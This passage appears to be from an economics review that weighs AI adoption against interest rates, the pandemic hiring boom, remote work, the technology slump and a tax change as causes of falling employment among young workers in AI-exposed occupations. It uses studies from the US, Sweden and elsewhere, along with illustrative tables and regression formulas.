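Iscenko and Curto Millet, who both work for Google, analyzed 238 million US job advertisements that Lightcast collected between September 2019 and August 2025. They sorted occupations by the same exposure score as the payroll study. Advertisements for the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of the year, so the decline began more than six months before ChatGPT's release.

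They also argue that the early losses came too fast for AI to have caused them. Among software engineers and customer service workers, the two occupations featured in the payroll study, almost half of the fall in young workers' employment had happened by June 2023. OpenAI had released the interface that lets companies build ChatGPT's technology into their own software just three months earlier. At the end of 2023, fewer than 10 percent of businesses with at least 250 employees planned to use AI to produce goods or services within six months.

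Employers could have changed their expectations about AI before they adopted it, but expectations about ChatGPT, which was released in November 2022, cannot have started a hiring slowdown that began that spring.

It is less clear whether the Federal Reserve caused the slowdown. Its first rate rise, on 16 March 2022, was only a quarter of a point. If six months is too short for firms to reorganize around a chatbot, a few weeks is also very short for so small a rise to slow hiring. Interest rates could more plausibly act quickly, because bond yields and mortgage rates had been climbing for months in anticipation, and a manager can freeze hiring without installing anything. But the pandemic hiring boom also ran out that spring, so the date alone cannot show which of the two slowed hiring.

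Iscenko and Curto Millet offer a reason why exposed occupations would be more sensitive to interest rates. About 38 percent of workers in the most exposed fifth are in information, finance and insurance, or professional and technical services, compared with under 2 percent in the least exposed fifth. They describe these sectors as the most sensitive to the cost of capital and to economic uncertainty, but do not estimate how sensitive each one is. Their other evidence is that advertisements for exposed jobs also fell more steeply in early 2020. This shows that hiring in exposed occupations can fall sharply without generative AI, but it is weak evidence about interest rates, which the Federal Reserve was cutting to zero at the time.

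### The ageing effect

A general hiring freeze can look like a decline specific to young workers. Iscenko and Curto Millet imagine an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, in which employers hire nobody and dismiss nobody for a year. The group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter, because nobody replaces those who turn 26. Every other age group stays the same size, because as many workers enter from the group below as age out.

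The size of this effect over several years depends on later hiring. The table below uses invented numbers for an occupation that normally hires 25 people aged 22 each year and keeps them all, so it has 100 workers aged 22 to 25.

| Workers aged 22 to 25 | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hiring in year 1, then normal hiring | 100 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 100 |
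| Hiring permanently a fifth lower | 100 | 95 | 90 | 85 | 80 | 80 |
| Hiring falls by 2 people more each year | 100 | 98 | 94 | 88 | 80 | 72 |

A single bad year leaves a missing cohort that moves up through the age range and out of it. A one-time, permanent cut in hiring shrinks the group for four years, and then the decline stops. If hiring keeps deteriorating, as it might if AI kept improving, the decline speeds up. The last two cases both lose 20 workers by year 4, so they can be told apart only by their paths up to then and by what happens the following year. These patterns would be less sharp in real occupations, because people also join at 24 and leave at 23.

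Ageing magnifies any difference in hiring between exposed and less exposed occupations, but it cannot create a gap by itself, so the cause of that difference still has to be found.

Iscenko and Curto Millet's figures on seniority fit their account. Job advertisements for junior and senior roles in the most exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel from the spring of 2022, and those for junior roles stabilized sooner. If AI were replacing junior workers in particular, advertisements for junior roles should have fallen further than those for senior roles.

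Economists at the New York Fed tested the same point in *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), an event study that also uses Lightcast data. They used exposure scores from Anthropic, under which a task is exposed only if people have been observed using AI for it, and compared occupations scoring at least 0.2 with the rest. The gap between junior and senior advertisements in exposed occupations fluctuated without a trend. Advertisements for exposed occupations declined relative to others, but the decline began before 2022, showed no clear break when ChatGPT appeared, and leveled off after 2023.

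The divergence began in 2021, which the economists rightly treat as evidence against AI as the cause. The timing also counts against interest rates, because the Federal Reserve did not raise them until March 2022. It better fits the reopening of restaurants, shops and hotels, whose vacancies soared in 2021.

Job advertisements could also miss an effect of AI, because a company can advertise the same junior post as before but hire someone with five years' experience. Payroll records would then show a loss of young workers that the advertisements would not. Economists also disagree about what the advertisements show. Smith (2026), in *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, sees an effect of AI in them, and reports that two thirds of Texas firms surveyed in May 2026 used AI, up from 40 percent two years earlier.

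### Putting the interest rate into the regression

Frank and colleagues tested the role of interest rates directly, using states' monthly unemployment-insurance records from January 2015 to October 2025. A worker's risk of claiming benefits is usually 20 to 80 percent lower in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed. This advantage grew in 2020 and 2021, when office staff could work from home. It narrowed sharply from early 2022 and disappeared in some quarters of 2023 to 2025.

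A term for exposure after ChatGPT's release was large and highly significant when first added to the model. A second term then let the effect of exposure vary with the federal funds rate. It was positive and significant, meaning that exposed workers lost more of their advantage as the rate rose, and a rate of 5 percent implied most of the narrowing that took place. With the second term included, the ChatGPT term was no longer significant, and adding it raised R², the share of variation the model accounts for, by less than 0.001.

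A standard difference-in-differences on these records finds a large effect of ChatGPT that vanishes once interest rates are included. This is a strong reason to doubt any study that treats November 2022 as a clean dividing line. It is weaker evidence that rates were the true cause, because the interest rate and the ChatGPT indicator rose at nearly the same time and stayed high. The top of the Federal Reserve's target range never exceeded 2.5 percent between January 2015 and mid-September 2022, and the bottom never fell below 3.75 percent between ChatGPT's release and the end of the data. A regression can separate the two effects only by using the smaller rate movements before and after the jump. When two variables overlap this much, the regression can attribute the effects of both to whichever fits slightly better.

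The low-rate months also include March 2020 to March 2022. Exposed workers were unusually safe then because the pandemic had put waiters and cleaners out of work, and the policy rate was near zero for the same reason. Part of the apparent sensitivity to interest rates may be the return of in-person jobs. The very small rise in R² is not decisive either. Most of the variation in claims comes from permanent differences between occupations and from swings such as the one in 2020, so a moderate effect of AI would raise R² very little.

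Unemployment claims after the release are better evidence against AI as the cause than the regression is. Unemployment risk in exposed occupations rose during 2022, then flattened or fell, and by 2025 was comparable to its pre-pandemic level. Frank and colleagues argue that the risk should have kept rising if AI was displacing workers as more firms adopted it. Computer occupations in a few states, including California and Washington, are exceptions.

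Frank and colleagues followed 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles to cover first-time applicants, who are missing from the claims records. Graduates of 2021 and later years entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes had. The gap opened months before ChatGPT's release, and in some cases a year before, in November 2021. That was four months before the first rate rise, so some of the early weakness in graduate hiring predates both ChatGPT and the rate rises.

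Their last test used university syllabuses. After ChatGPT's release, graduates whose courses had taught more of what language models can do found their first job faster than other graduates, and earned more if they entered a highly exposed occupation. AI had evidently not made those skills worthless to new graduates. But the syllabuses date from 2017 or earlier, and students on such courses may have had better prospects for other reasons.

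### A seven-month gap in Sweden

Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, first raised its rate in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT. Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues (2026), in *Same Storm, Different Boats*, used the interval as a test. They took 4.6 million advertisements from the country's largest recruitment site and estimated

$$\ln(postings_{it}) = \alpha_i + \gamma_t + \beta_1\,(PostRB_t \times High_i) + \beta_2\,(PostGPT_t \times High_i) + \varepsilon_{it}$$

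Here $i$ is an occupation and $t$ is a month. $High_i$ is 1 for the most exposed quarter of occupations, $PostRB_t$ is 1 from April 2022 onward, and $PostGPT_t$ is 1 from December 2022 onward. The coefficient $\beta_1$ is the change in the gap between exposed and other occupations after rates began to rise, and $\beta_2$ is any further change after ChatGPT's release.

The estimate of $\beta_1$ is −0.127, a fall of about 12 percent, and is clearly distinguishable from zero. The estimate of $\beta_2$ is −0.062, a fall of about 6 percent, with a p-value of 0.11. Advertisements for exposed jobs thus dropped mainly in the spring and summer of 2022. When Lodefalk and colleagues used the exposure score by Eloundou and her co-authors instead of their own, more of the fall came after ChatGPT's release, so the result depends partly on the choice of score.

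The two coefficients do not fully separate the effects of interest rates and AI. The Riksbank kept raising rates until September 2023, and employers may have responded with a delay. $\beta_2$ includes any such effects, which would overstate the harm from AI. In the other direction, $\beta_1$ compares eight months of 2022 with a base period that starts in January 2020, so it also includes the recovery from the pandemic.

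A second result is hard to reconcile with the headline conclusion. Lodefalk and colleagues measured how strongly each occupation responds to monetary policy and found almost no correlation with AI exposure (0.04). They take this to mean that rates and AI work through distinct channels. But if exposed occupations are no more sensitive to rates than others, a rate rise should reduce advertisements equally in both groups and leave $\beta_1$ at zero. Higher rates can therefore explain the broad fall in Swedish advertisements, which affected every exposure group, but not easily the extra 12 percent fall in exposed occupations. The timing suggests that AI didn't cause that extra fall either.

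Lodefalk and colleagues found a different pattern in Sweden's employment registers, which cover everyone in work, using the same kind of within-employer comparison as the US payroll study. By the first half of 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen 5.5 percent relative to less exposed occupations at the same employers. The fall was 4.9 percent for those aged 26 to 30, while employment of people over 50 rose 1.3 percent.

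The timing of the decline in these figures fits AI better than interest rates. Most of the decline among the youngest workers came in 2024 and 2025, and the Riksbank began cutting rates in May 2024. Averaged over the period after ChatGPT, the effect is only 1 percent. When the economists moved the dividing line to July 2022, between the first rate rise and ChatGPT, the estimates stayed flat through 2023 and fell only afterward. However, the exposed and less exposed groups were not moving in parallel beforehand, and the earlier differences are about as large as the 1 percent average. For workers under 30, the earlier differences ran in the opposite direction to the later decline, so extending the old trend would make that decline look larger. A Finnish study with a similar design found no effect on young workers.

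A hiring freeze in 2022 could account for part of the Swedish pattern. People who weren't hired at 24 in 2022 were 27 in 2025, so by then the freeze would have lowered employment in the 26-to-30 group. It would not explain why employment in the youngest group fell faster after interest rates had started to come down.

### Which jobs are sensitive to interest rates

In the United States, the argument depends on whether exposed occupations are more sensitive to interest rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this by adding a control for each occupation's sensitivity, using data from a 2020 paper by Gregor Zens, Maximilian Böck and Thomas Zörner on how monetary policy affects different workers. The table shows how much less employment grew among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth from November 2022 to June 2026. Standard errors are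 in parentheses.

| Percentage points | No controls | With rate sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Firms with records since 2018 | −17.9 (3.6) | −17.8 (4.1) |
| Firms with records since 2021 | −19.3 (3.3) | −17.4 (3.8) |

The control removes a tenth of a point in one sample and about two points in the other. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had reported in February 2026 that, in the same data, occupations with more AI exposure are on average less sensitive to interest rates, with construction as the clearest example of a rate-sensitive job that has little exposure to AI. When they split occupations at the median of rate sensitivity, the most exposed jobs in both halves lost more young workers than the average job did.

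If that ranking is right, the confounding effect would be reversed, and higher interest rates would have made exposed jobs look better by comparison. Iscenko and Curto Millet nevertheless cite the same 2020 paper to support their own view, because it found that workers whose tasks are easy to automate suffer more when monetary policy tightens. Both readings can be accurate, because an occupation can be easy to automate in the sense used before 2020 without being highly exposed to language models. Economists then mostly used the term for routine work that machines or ordinary software could do, such as assembly and form-filling. Language models are also good at drafting contracts and writing code, which those older measures would mostly have counted as hard to automate.

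The larger problem is that interest-rate sensitivities from before 2020 may not describe what happened in 2022. In earlier tightenings, higher rates worked largely through house building, vehicles and machinery. This time US construction employment kept growing through 2023 and 2024, while software companies, which had expanded on cheap capital, cut staff. If the industries that rates hit hardest had changed, the old ranking would put construction workers at the top and rank programmers too low. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the data also group occupations coarsely and do not distinguish young workers from older ones.

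If a measure captures sensitivity to interest rates poorly, controlling for it removes only part of their effect. Suppose that interest rates caused 10 of the 18 points, but the measure captures only a tenth of the differences in sensitivity. Controlling for it would then remove roughly one point, and the result would look much like the one in the table. The nearly unchanged estimate shows that occupations which suffered from past rate rises do not account for the gap, but the 2022 rises may still have contributed to it.

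Firm-time effects are the better control here because they do not require ranking occupations by rate sensitivity. When they are included, the payroll decline starts only in 2024, so higher borrowing costs may well have caused some of the losses in 2023.

### What happened when rates came down

The payroll gap grew from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in mid-2026, when the policy rate was a quarter of a point below its level at ChatGPT's release. Interest rates therefore cannot explain the gap if employers respond immediately to the current rate.

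The interest-rate explanation fits the evidence better if it allows for delays. By November 2022 the Federal Reserve had already raised rates by 3.75 points, but employers had had only a few months to react, and the number of young workers had hardly begun to reflect the lower hiring. As the second row of the ageing table shows, a single lasting drop in hiring in 2022 could keep shrinking the 22-to-25 group into 2026. The payroll gap grew by about half a point a month up to July 2025 and slightly more slowly over the following eleven months, which is at least compatible with this explanation. A worsening effect of AI would be expected to make the gap grow faster.

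The weakness of the delayed version is that it requires hiring in exposed occupations to have stayed low while rates fell 1.75 points from their peak. Supporters could answer that rates are still far above their 2021 level, or that firms that learned to manage with fewer juniors never went back. Either is possible, but the second explanation no longer depends on interest rates, and hiring would look the same if AI had made it practical to manage with fewer juniors.

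The Federal Reserve cuts rates when it sees hiring weaken, so falling rates and a widening gap can occur together even if cheaper credit does help young applicants. In its October 2025 statement, for example, the Federal Reserve (2025) noted that job gains had slowed and judged that the risks to employment had risen. A general recovery is a stronger test, because entrants should gain most when hiring picks up. Berger (2026), in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*, reported that the US labor market recovery of 2026 had regained momentum after a pause of a few months. The payroll data, which end in June, show no sign that exposed young workers had begun to catch up, but they cover little of that recovery.

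After 2023, advertisements for exposed jobs stopped falling relative to those for other jobs, according to the Liberty Street Economics event study. The gap should have widened if AI was the cause and started to close if interest rates were, so neither explanation fits well. Benefit claims in exposed occupations also stopped rising, at least until October 2025.

By contrast, *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak 2026), a Cleveland Fed analysis from November, found that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. These workers were taking longer to find new jobs, but they were not losing jobs at a faster pace. Dominski, Boes and Lee, who measured from early 2023, found no such rise for workers under 30. Kaymak's earlier starting point may explain part of the difference, since many exposed occupations were still short of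 staff in late 2022.

Any hiring freeze slows job finding, so Kaymak's result describes how the damage occurs but not what caused it. The share of the slowdown that falls on exposed workers is more useful for identifying the cause. Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) found in *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates* that almost the entire recent rise in US unemployment came from people leaving unemployment more slowly, and that job finding fell more in highly exposed occupations. But in *Aggregate or Structural?* (2026), they found that less exposed workers account for roughly half of the total decline in job finding since mid-2023, and they call AI exposure an important factor but not the dominant one. Weak demand and AI together would be expected to slow job finding for both groups, and more for exposed workers, but interest rates alone would produce the same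 pattern if exposed jobs were more sensitive to them.

In January 2026, the Dallas Fed attributed lower employment of young people in exposed jobs mainly to fewer of them moving straight from outside the workforce into a job, rather than to layoffs or slow job finding among the unemployed. A student who starts work the week after graduating never counts as unemployed, so a fall in such hiring would not show up in a study of unemployment spells until the graduates began looking for work. By September, Smith (2026), also at the Dallas Fed, had concluded in *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates* that generative AI had reduced demand for jobs whose tasks it can do more efficiently than people.

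Some of the weakness among graduates began long before the interest rate rises of 2022 or the release of generative AI tools. Cline and Kaymak (2025), in *Are Young College Graduates Losing Their Edge in the Job Market?*, trace a decline in young graduates' job-finding rate back to about 2000. By 2025 the unemployment gap between them and high school graduates of the same age was the smallest since the late 1970s. Such a long trend does not cause a sudden break in 2022, but any comparison of graduate-heavy occupations with others will include a few years of it.

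From 2026 on, interest rates will be harder to treat as separate from AI. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) for September record that Treasury yields had risen about 0.35 percentage points since the previous meeting, and that market commentary attributed the rise partly to heavy borrowing for AI infrastructure. If borrowing for data centers raises interest rates and a company hires fewer trainees as a result, AI has reduced employment, but a study that controls for interest rates will remove that effect from its estimate.

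## The pandemic, remote work, the technology slump and later shocks

Between 2020 and 2022, interest rates changed, and employers of office workers also hired heavily and then stopped, let staff work from home and, in the technology sector, began laying people off. Each of these changes affected AI-exposed occupations differently from others, so each could produce a gap between the two groups that looks like an effect of AI.

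### The pandemic boom and its unwinding

Employment in exposed occupations rose relative to other occupations in 2020 because more of their work could be done from home, as with accountants compared with waiters. In the payroll records, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that hiring fell less in the most exposed occupations and that departures fell more. Exposed occupations then gained as spending shifted to online services. In *AI and Coder Employment*, Crane and Soto (2026) calculate that jobs at software publishers grew by 10.4 percent a year between February 2020 and October 2022, compared with 0.7 percent for total private employment.

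The next table uses invented numbers, in log points relative to 2019, for a world in which AI has no effect.

| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More exposed occupations | 0 | −4 | +1 | +3 | +5 |
| Less exposed occupations | 0 | −14 | −8 | −2 | +5 |
| Gap | 0 | +10 | +9 | +5 | 0 |

Measuring from 2019 to 2025 correctly shows no change in the gap between exposed occupations and the others. Starting from 2020 shows a relative loss of 10 log points for exposed occupations, and starting from 2021 shows a loss of 9, but both losses reflect the return of waiters and cleaners to work.

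In the payroll records, the real gap was back at its 2018–2019 level by November 2022. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors argue that the end of the boom cannot explain the widening after that. But a hiring boom can cause a shortfall years later. Suppose an employer normally hires 25 people aged 22 each year and keeps them all. In 2021 it hires 50, then cuts back for two years.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
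|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People hired at 22 | 25 | 50 | 10 | 15 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Workers aged 22 to 25 | 100 | 125 | 110 | 100 | 100 | 75 | 90 | 100 |

From 2021 to 2023 the employer hires 75 people, as many as in three normal years. The number of young workers returns to normal in 2023 and stays there for a year. It then drops by a quarter in 2025, when the large class of 2021 turns 26. Real employers hire at several ages, which would make the dip shallower and longer.

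A boom of this kind could therefore account for some of the decline below the old level, but that part of the decline would eventually have to end. The payroll gap was still widening in June 2026, which the boom can explain only if employers kept hiring below normal for much longer than two years.

Dominski, Boes and Lee tested for a slump across educated office work. Their estimate for workers under 30 (−8.20 log points per standard deviation of exposure change) did not shrink when they compared occupations only within the same major group. When they dropped each major group in turn, the estimate ranged from −8.96 to −6.23, and it was weakest without office and administrative support. A general slump in office work after the boom would have weakened the within-group estimate, unless the boom had also been larger in the more exposed jobs of each group.

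### Why remote work might cost beginners jobs

Remote work has increased about fourfold since the pandemic, mostly in jobs done on a computer. It may harm beginners because they learn partly from the colleagues around them. *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2026) describes a Fortune 500 company where people who sat near their teammates received more feedback on their work, and younger workers lost the most when they did not. The company hired fewer inexperienced people while its offices were closed. It went back to hiring them after the offices reopened, except on teams spread across several locations.

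Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, formalize this idea. An employer compares the long-run value of a senior hire, $V_S$, with that of a junior hire, $V_J$:

$$V_S = \frac{m_S - w_S}{r + \delta_S}, \qquad V_J = \frac{m_J - w_J + \lambda V_S}{r + \lambda + \delta_J}$$

Here $m$ is what the worker adds to output in a year, $w$ is the wage, $r$ is the interest rate and $\delta$ is the share of such workers who leave each year. For juniors, $m_J$ is net of the senior time spent supervising them, and $\lambda$ is the share who become seniors each year. If juniors and seniors cost the same to recruit, the junior share of hires is $V_J/(V_J + V_S)$.

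Suppose that a senior adds $20,000 a year more than the wage, the interest rate is 5 percent and 15 percent of seniors leave each year. A senior hire is then worth $100,000. A junior adds $4,000 more than the wage, 20 percent of juniors leave and 25 percent are promoted each year, so a junior hire is worth (4,000 + 25,000) / 0.5, or $58,000. The junior share of hires is 37 percent. If remote work takes up $2,000 more of senior time per junior and reduces the promotion rate to 20 percent, the value of a junior hire falls to about $48,900 and the junior share to 33 percent. (In the full model, the extra supervision also makes senior time scarcer and more valuable, which lowers the share further.)

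### Remote work and AI in the same regression

Lambert and Schindler tested the idea on 243 million new hires, taken mostly from online résumés, and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. They measured an occupation's exposure to remote work by the share of its advertisements in 2021 and 2022 that offered at least one remote day. They measured exposure to AI with the score by Eloundou and her co-authors. Across 683 occupations, the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.77.

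The table shows how much the junior share of new hires changed between the years before the pandemic and 2023–2025, in percentage points per standard deviation of each exposure.

| | Each exposure alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|
| Remote work, by state and occupation | −1.69 | −1.42 |
| AI, by state and occupation | −1.34 | −0.41 |
| Remote work, by firm and occupation | −1.88 | −1.57 |
| AI, by firm and occupation | −1.59 | −0.45 |

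Exposure to remote work and exposure to AI each seem to explain the decline in junior hiring when considered alone. When both are in the regression, the remote-work coefficient falls by less than a fifth and the AI coefficient by about 70 percent. For the share of advertisements that ask for no more than three years' experience, the AI coefficient changes sign. The pattern holds in 15 of 16 combinations of country, outcome and level of detail. The exception is new hires in the United Kingdom, where both effects are significant in one design.

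Lambert and Schindler also used actual remote work in place of exposure. They compared firms that advertised remote jobs in 2021 or 2022 with firms that did not but had a similar mix of occupations. The junior share fell by 1.0 to 1.3 points more at the firms that offered remote work. Firms choose whether to offer it, so the two groups may differ in other ways. Lambert and Schindler could not run a matching test for AI adoption because no equally broad measure of it existed. Their results do not cover 2026, and they do not rule out large effects of AI on other parts of the labor market.

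The timing also fits poorly with remote work as an explanation. Offices emptied in March 2020, but Lambert and Schindler date the sharp fall in the junior share to late 2022. They suggest that hiring changed only after emergency arrangements had become permanent. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, a newsletter post about the same chart, puts the start of the decline in early 2022. An earlier start would fit remote work better than ChatGPT, but a few months' difference on a chart is weak evidence for either.

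Emanuel and her co-authors find that unemployment among college graduates under 29 rose from 3.1 percent in 2017–2019 to 3.7 percent in 2022–2025, while it fell slightly among more experienced graduates. The rise came from occupations that people can do remotely, such as software engineering, where young graduates' unemployment rose by almost one percentage point. In other jobs, such as mechanical engineering, young graduates' relative unemployment rose in 2020 and soon came back down. From this comparison, they estimate that remote work explains 64 percent of the increase among young graduates between 2017–2019 and 2022–2024.

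They acknowledge that the figure is a rough calculation. Besides the effect of remote work, it includes the effects of whatever else happened to young people in remotable jobs, such as the end of the hiring boom, which happened in largely the same occupations. The early rise is better evidence that something other than AI was involved, since it began with the pandemic. Joshua Mask, an economist at Temple University, also points to remote work and finds no consistent harm in AI-exposed occupations, according to the university's *New Temple study suggests remote work not AI may be hurting young* (2026).

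### Why two similar scores are hard to separate

A regression can tell two exposures apart only through occupations where they disagree. If their correlation is $\rho$, including both multiplies the variance of each estimate by

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

compared with two unrelated exposures. With $\rho = 0.77$ the variance is 2.5 times as large, and the standard error is 1.6 times as large. In the United Kingdom, where Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, report a correlation of 0.82 between AI exposure and the scope for remote work, the variance is about three times as large. Millions of records can make up for that loss of precision, and Lambert and Schindler's estimates are precise enough.

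Relying on a few unusual occupations to separate the effects of AI from those of remote work is more of a problem. In the payroll study, bank tellers, receptionists and bookkeeping clerks have high AI exposure but mostly work on site, while therapists, lawyers and sales managers can work remotely and have relatively low exposure. If banks close branches because customers use their phones, the fall in the number of tellers counts as evidence that AI, rather than remote work, reduced employment.

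Errors in the scores also matter more. Suppose that AI has an effect $b$ and remote work has none, and that an economist measures remote work exactly but AI exposure with random noise of variance $\nu$ (true exposure has variance 1). The regression with both then gives, on average,

$$\hat b_{AI} = b\,\frac{1-\rho^2}{1-\rho^2+\nu}, \qquad \hat b_{remote} = b\,\frac{\rho\,\nu}{1-\rho^2+\nu}$$

With $\rho = 0.8$ and $\nu = 0.36$, noise makes up about a quarter of the variance of the AI score. The AI coefficient falls to half its true size, and the coefficient on remote work, which has no effect in this example, is 40 percent of the true AI effect. If remote work were left out, the AI coefficient would keep about three quarters of its true size. The same arithmetic applies in reverse if remote work is the real cause and its score is the noisier one.

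Lambert and Schindler simulated this kind of error by assigning the whole effect to AI and adding noise to the AI score. They report a misattribution rate of only 4.8 percent for new hires even when the noise had as much variance as the signal, so random noise is unlikely to have produced their entire result. The simulation does not cover systematic errors. For example, a score from 2023 may underrate jobs that later models do well.

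### The payroll records disagree

Brynjolfsson and colleagues added Lambert and Schindler's data on remote work to their own regressions and also tried an older index of whether people can do a job at home. The table shows how each control changes the shortfall among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations, with standard errors in parentheses.

| Percentage points | No controls | Share of advertisements offering remote work | Whether the job can be done at home |
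|---|---|---|---|
| Firms with records since 2018 | −17.9 (3.6) | −15.2 (4.6) | −17.3 (4.0) |
| Firms with records since 2021 | −19.3 (3.3) | −18.5 (4.7) | −17.1 (3.7) |

Neither control removes more than three points. Exposed occupations also did worse when the economists looked only at jobs that people cannot do from home. This is the strongest evidence that remote work is not the whole explanation, because remote work cannot have hurt the training of young receptionists and tellers very much.

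The economists then applied Lambert and Schindler's method to payroll records as closely as they could. AI exposure still predicted a decline in the junior share of new hires after they controlled for remote work. They attribute the disagreement to the data, since the résumés come mostly from LinkedIn and the payroll sample overrepresents larger firms.

The two teams also define "junior" differently. Lambert and Schindler use a data company's classification of job titles and work histories, while the payroll replication uses age. A 40-year-old who retrains as a bookkeeper may therefore count as junior in the résumé data but not in the payroll data. If employers stop calling entry-level analysts "junior", the résumé data show a decline in junior jobs that does not appear in the payroll data.

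Dominski, Boes and Lee used a third source, the CPS, which since October 2022 has asked people whether they worked at home for pay in the survey week, and for how many hours. The table gives their estimate for the number of workers under 30, in log points per standard deviation of exposure change.

| Remote-work control | Estimate |
|---|---|
| None | −8.20 (1.92) |
| Change in the share working remotely, 2023 to 2026 | −7.60 (1.99) |
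| Share working remotely at the start | −5.67 (2.69) |
| Both of these | −4.70 (2.79) |
| Hours worked remotely | −4.42 (2.71) |

Controlling for the change in remote work hardly affects the result, but this is a weak test because most of the shift to remote work happened in 2020 and 2021, leaving little change after 2023. If employers adjusted their hiring slowly, occupations where remote work was already common would keep losing beginners even after it stopped spreading. The relevant control for that possibility is the starting level of remote work, which affects the result much more.

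At least half of the decline remains in the best estimate from every version, but these estimates are imprecise. With both controls, the 95 percent range runs from about −10 to +1, so the data are compatible with almost no effect of AI exposure and with one larger than the original estimate. Dominski and his co-authors also warn that AI may itself change how much people work at home, in which case controlling for home working would remove part of AI's effect.

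Remote work and AI may also have acted together. The Forked Lightning post argues that remote work made junior jobs easier to hand to AI by separating them into routine, machine-readable pieces. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that firms that adopted remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI. If so, a regression that splits the decline between remote work and AI will attribute to remote work some losses that would not have happened without AI.

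### The technology slump and Section 174

The technology sector stopped growing at about the same time ChatGPT appeared. Besides higher interest rates, Crane and Soto cite consumers shifting their spending back from online services, lower advertising revenue at Google and Meta, and falling cryptocurrency prices, which contributed to the collapse of the exchange FTX in November 2022. Job postings for software developers on Indeed fell by more than half over 2022 and 2023.

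A tax change also raised the cost of employing programmers. Until 2022, a US company could deduct all its research spending, including developers' salaries, from that year's taxable income. The Tax Cuts and Jobs Act of 2017 amended Section 174 of the tax code so that, from 2022, companies had to spread the deduction for domestic research over five years.

Suppose a start-up takes in $1 million in revenue and spends all of it on developers. Under the old rule it had no taxable profit. If it can deduct only a fifth of the salaries in the first year, it has a taxable profit of $800,000 and owes $168,000 at the 21 percent corporate rate, although it has no money left. A company that spends the same amount every year catches up by the fifth year, when it deducts a fifth of each of five years' salaries. The rule therefore hurt new and fast-growing companies most, and these were the companies that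 had been hiring.

Economists disagree about how much the Section 174 change reduced research spending. Crane and Soto cite one study that finds a reduction and another, covering more firms and a longer period, that finds no fall in companies' internal research. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in July 2025. If Section 174 had been a main cause of the decline among young workers, the gap should have begun to narrow within the following year, but it did not.

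The simplest way to test whether the technology slump explains the results is to remove the technology sector. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the shortfall among young workers was essentially the same without computer occupations and only slightly smaller without firms in information and computer systems design. Removing computer occupations hardly changed Dominski, Boes and Lee's estimate either, and removing scientists as well left it at −8.15. Controlling for each occupation's mix of industries shrank it to −6.57 (standard error 2.18), so industry trends could explain about a fifth of it.

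Programmers are a small part of the young workforce in exposed occupations, so neither the slump nor the tax change is the main reason that fewer young people work in those occupations. Whether AI has reduced the number of programmers is a separate question.

### A slowdown among coders

Crane and Soto, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, use the CPS to study people of all ages in programming-heavy jobs, whom they call coders. Coders make up about 3.7 percent of US employment. Their number grew by about 4.9 percent a year before ChatGPT and about 1 percent a year afterward, a drop of 3.9 percentage points.

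Their problem is that coders work in industries that were slowing down anyway. They therefore calculate how fast coder employment would have grown if it had kept pace with the industries that employ coders:

$$z_t = \sum_i s_{i,t-1}\, g_{i,t}$$

Here $s_{i,t-1}$ is the share of coders who worked in industry $i$ in the previous month, and $g_{i,t}$ is the growth of all other employment in that industry. Suppose half of all coders work in software, where other employment grows by 1 percent, and half in banking, where it grows by 3 percent. Coder employment should then grow by 2 percent. If it falls by 1 percent, Crane and Soto attribute the 3-point shortfall to something specific to coders.

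By this measure, coder growth slowed by 3.2 percentage points a year after ChatGPT's release. The slowdown was 3.0 points without the pandemic months and 4.4 points without 2022 and 2023. It was 3.0 points in industries where coders are less than a tenth of the workforce, where the slump and the tax change should have mattered less. The least AI-exposed fifth of occupations showed no such break in the main sample, but showed a smaller one without 2022 and 2023.

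A slowdown of this size over three years means about 500,000 fewer coder jobs than there would otherwise have been. Crane and Soto caution against treating that number as jobs eliminated by AI, because many would-be coders would have found other work and AI may have raised demand elsewhere.

Their method fully removes an industry shock only if the shock changes employment in every occupation by the same proportion. That assumption is doubtful for 2022. A software company that hired too many programmers during the pandemic would cut programmers and keep its accountants, and the calculation would count the difference as an effect specific to programmers. The tax change has a similar effect because it raised the cost of developers relative to other staff.

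The timing is unclear as well. The gap between actual and predicted employment became much wider only in mid-2024, which fits a gradual spread of AI. But a statistical test for breaks in the series found one in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release. Crane and Soto think the test merged the end of the pandemic with a later break. The results also depend on who counts as a coder. When they made the group about a quarter larger or smaller, roughly half of the estimates lost statistical significance.

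### New shocks in 2025 and 2026

Later studies have to deal with a new set of events. Dominski, Boes and Lee date the wide use of reasoning models to January 2025 and of agents to January 2026. A new US administration also took office in January 2025, and several of its policies affected employment in the following months. The last column of the table gives the error each event would probably cause in an uncorrected comparison of more and less exposed occupations.

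| Event | Jobs most directly affected | Probable error |
|---|---|---|
| Federal hiring freeze and job cuts, from January 2025 | Office and professional jobs in government, at contractors and at universities | Overstates losses from AI |
| Tighter immigration enforcement, from January 2025 | Construction, farm work, kitchens, cleaning | Hides losses from AI |
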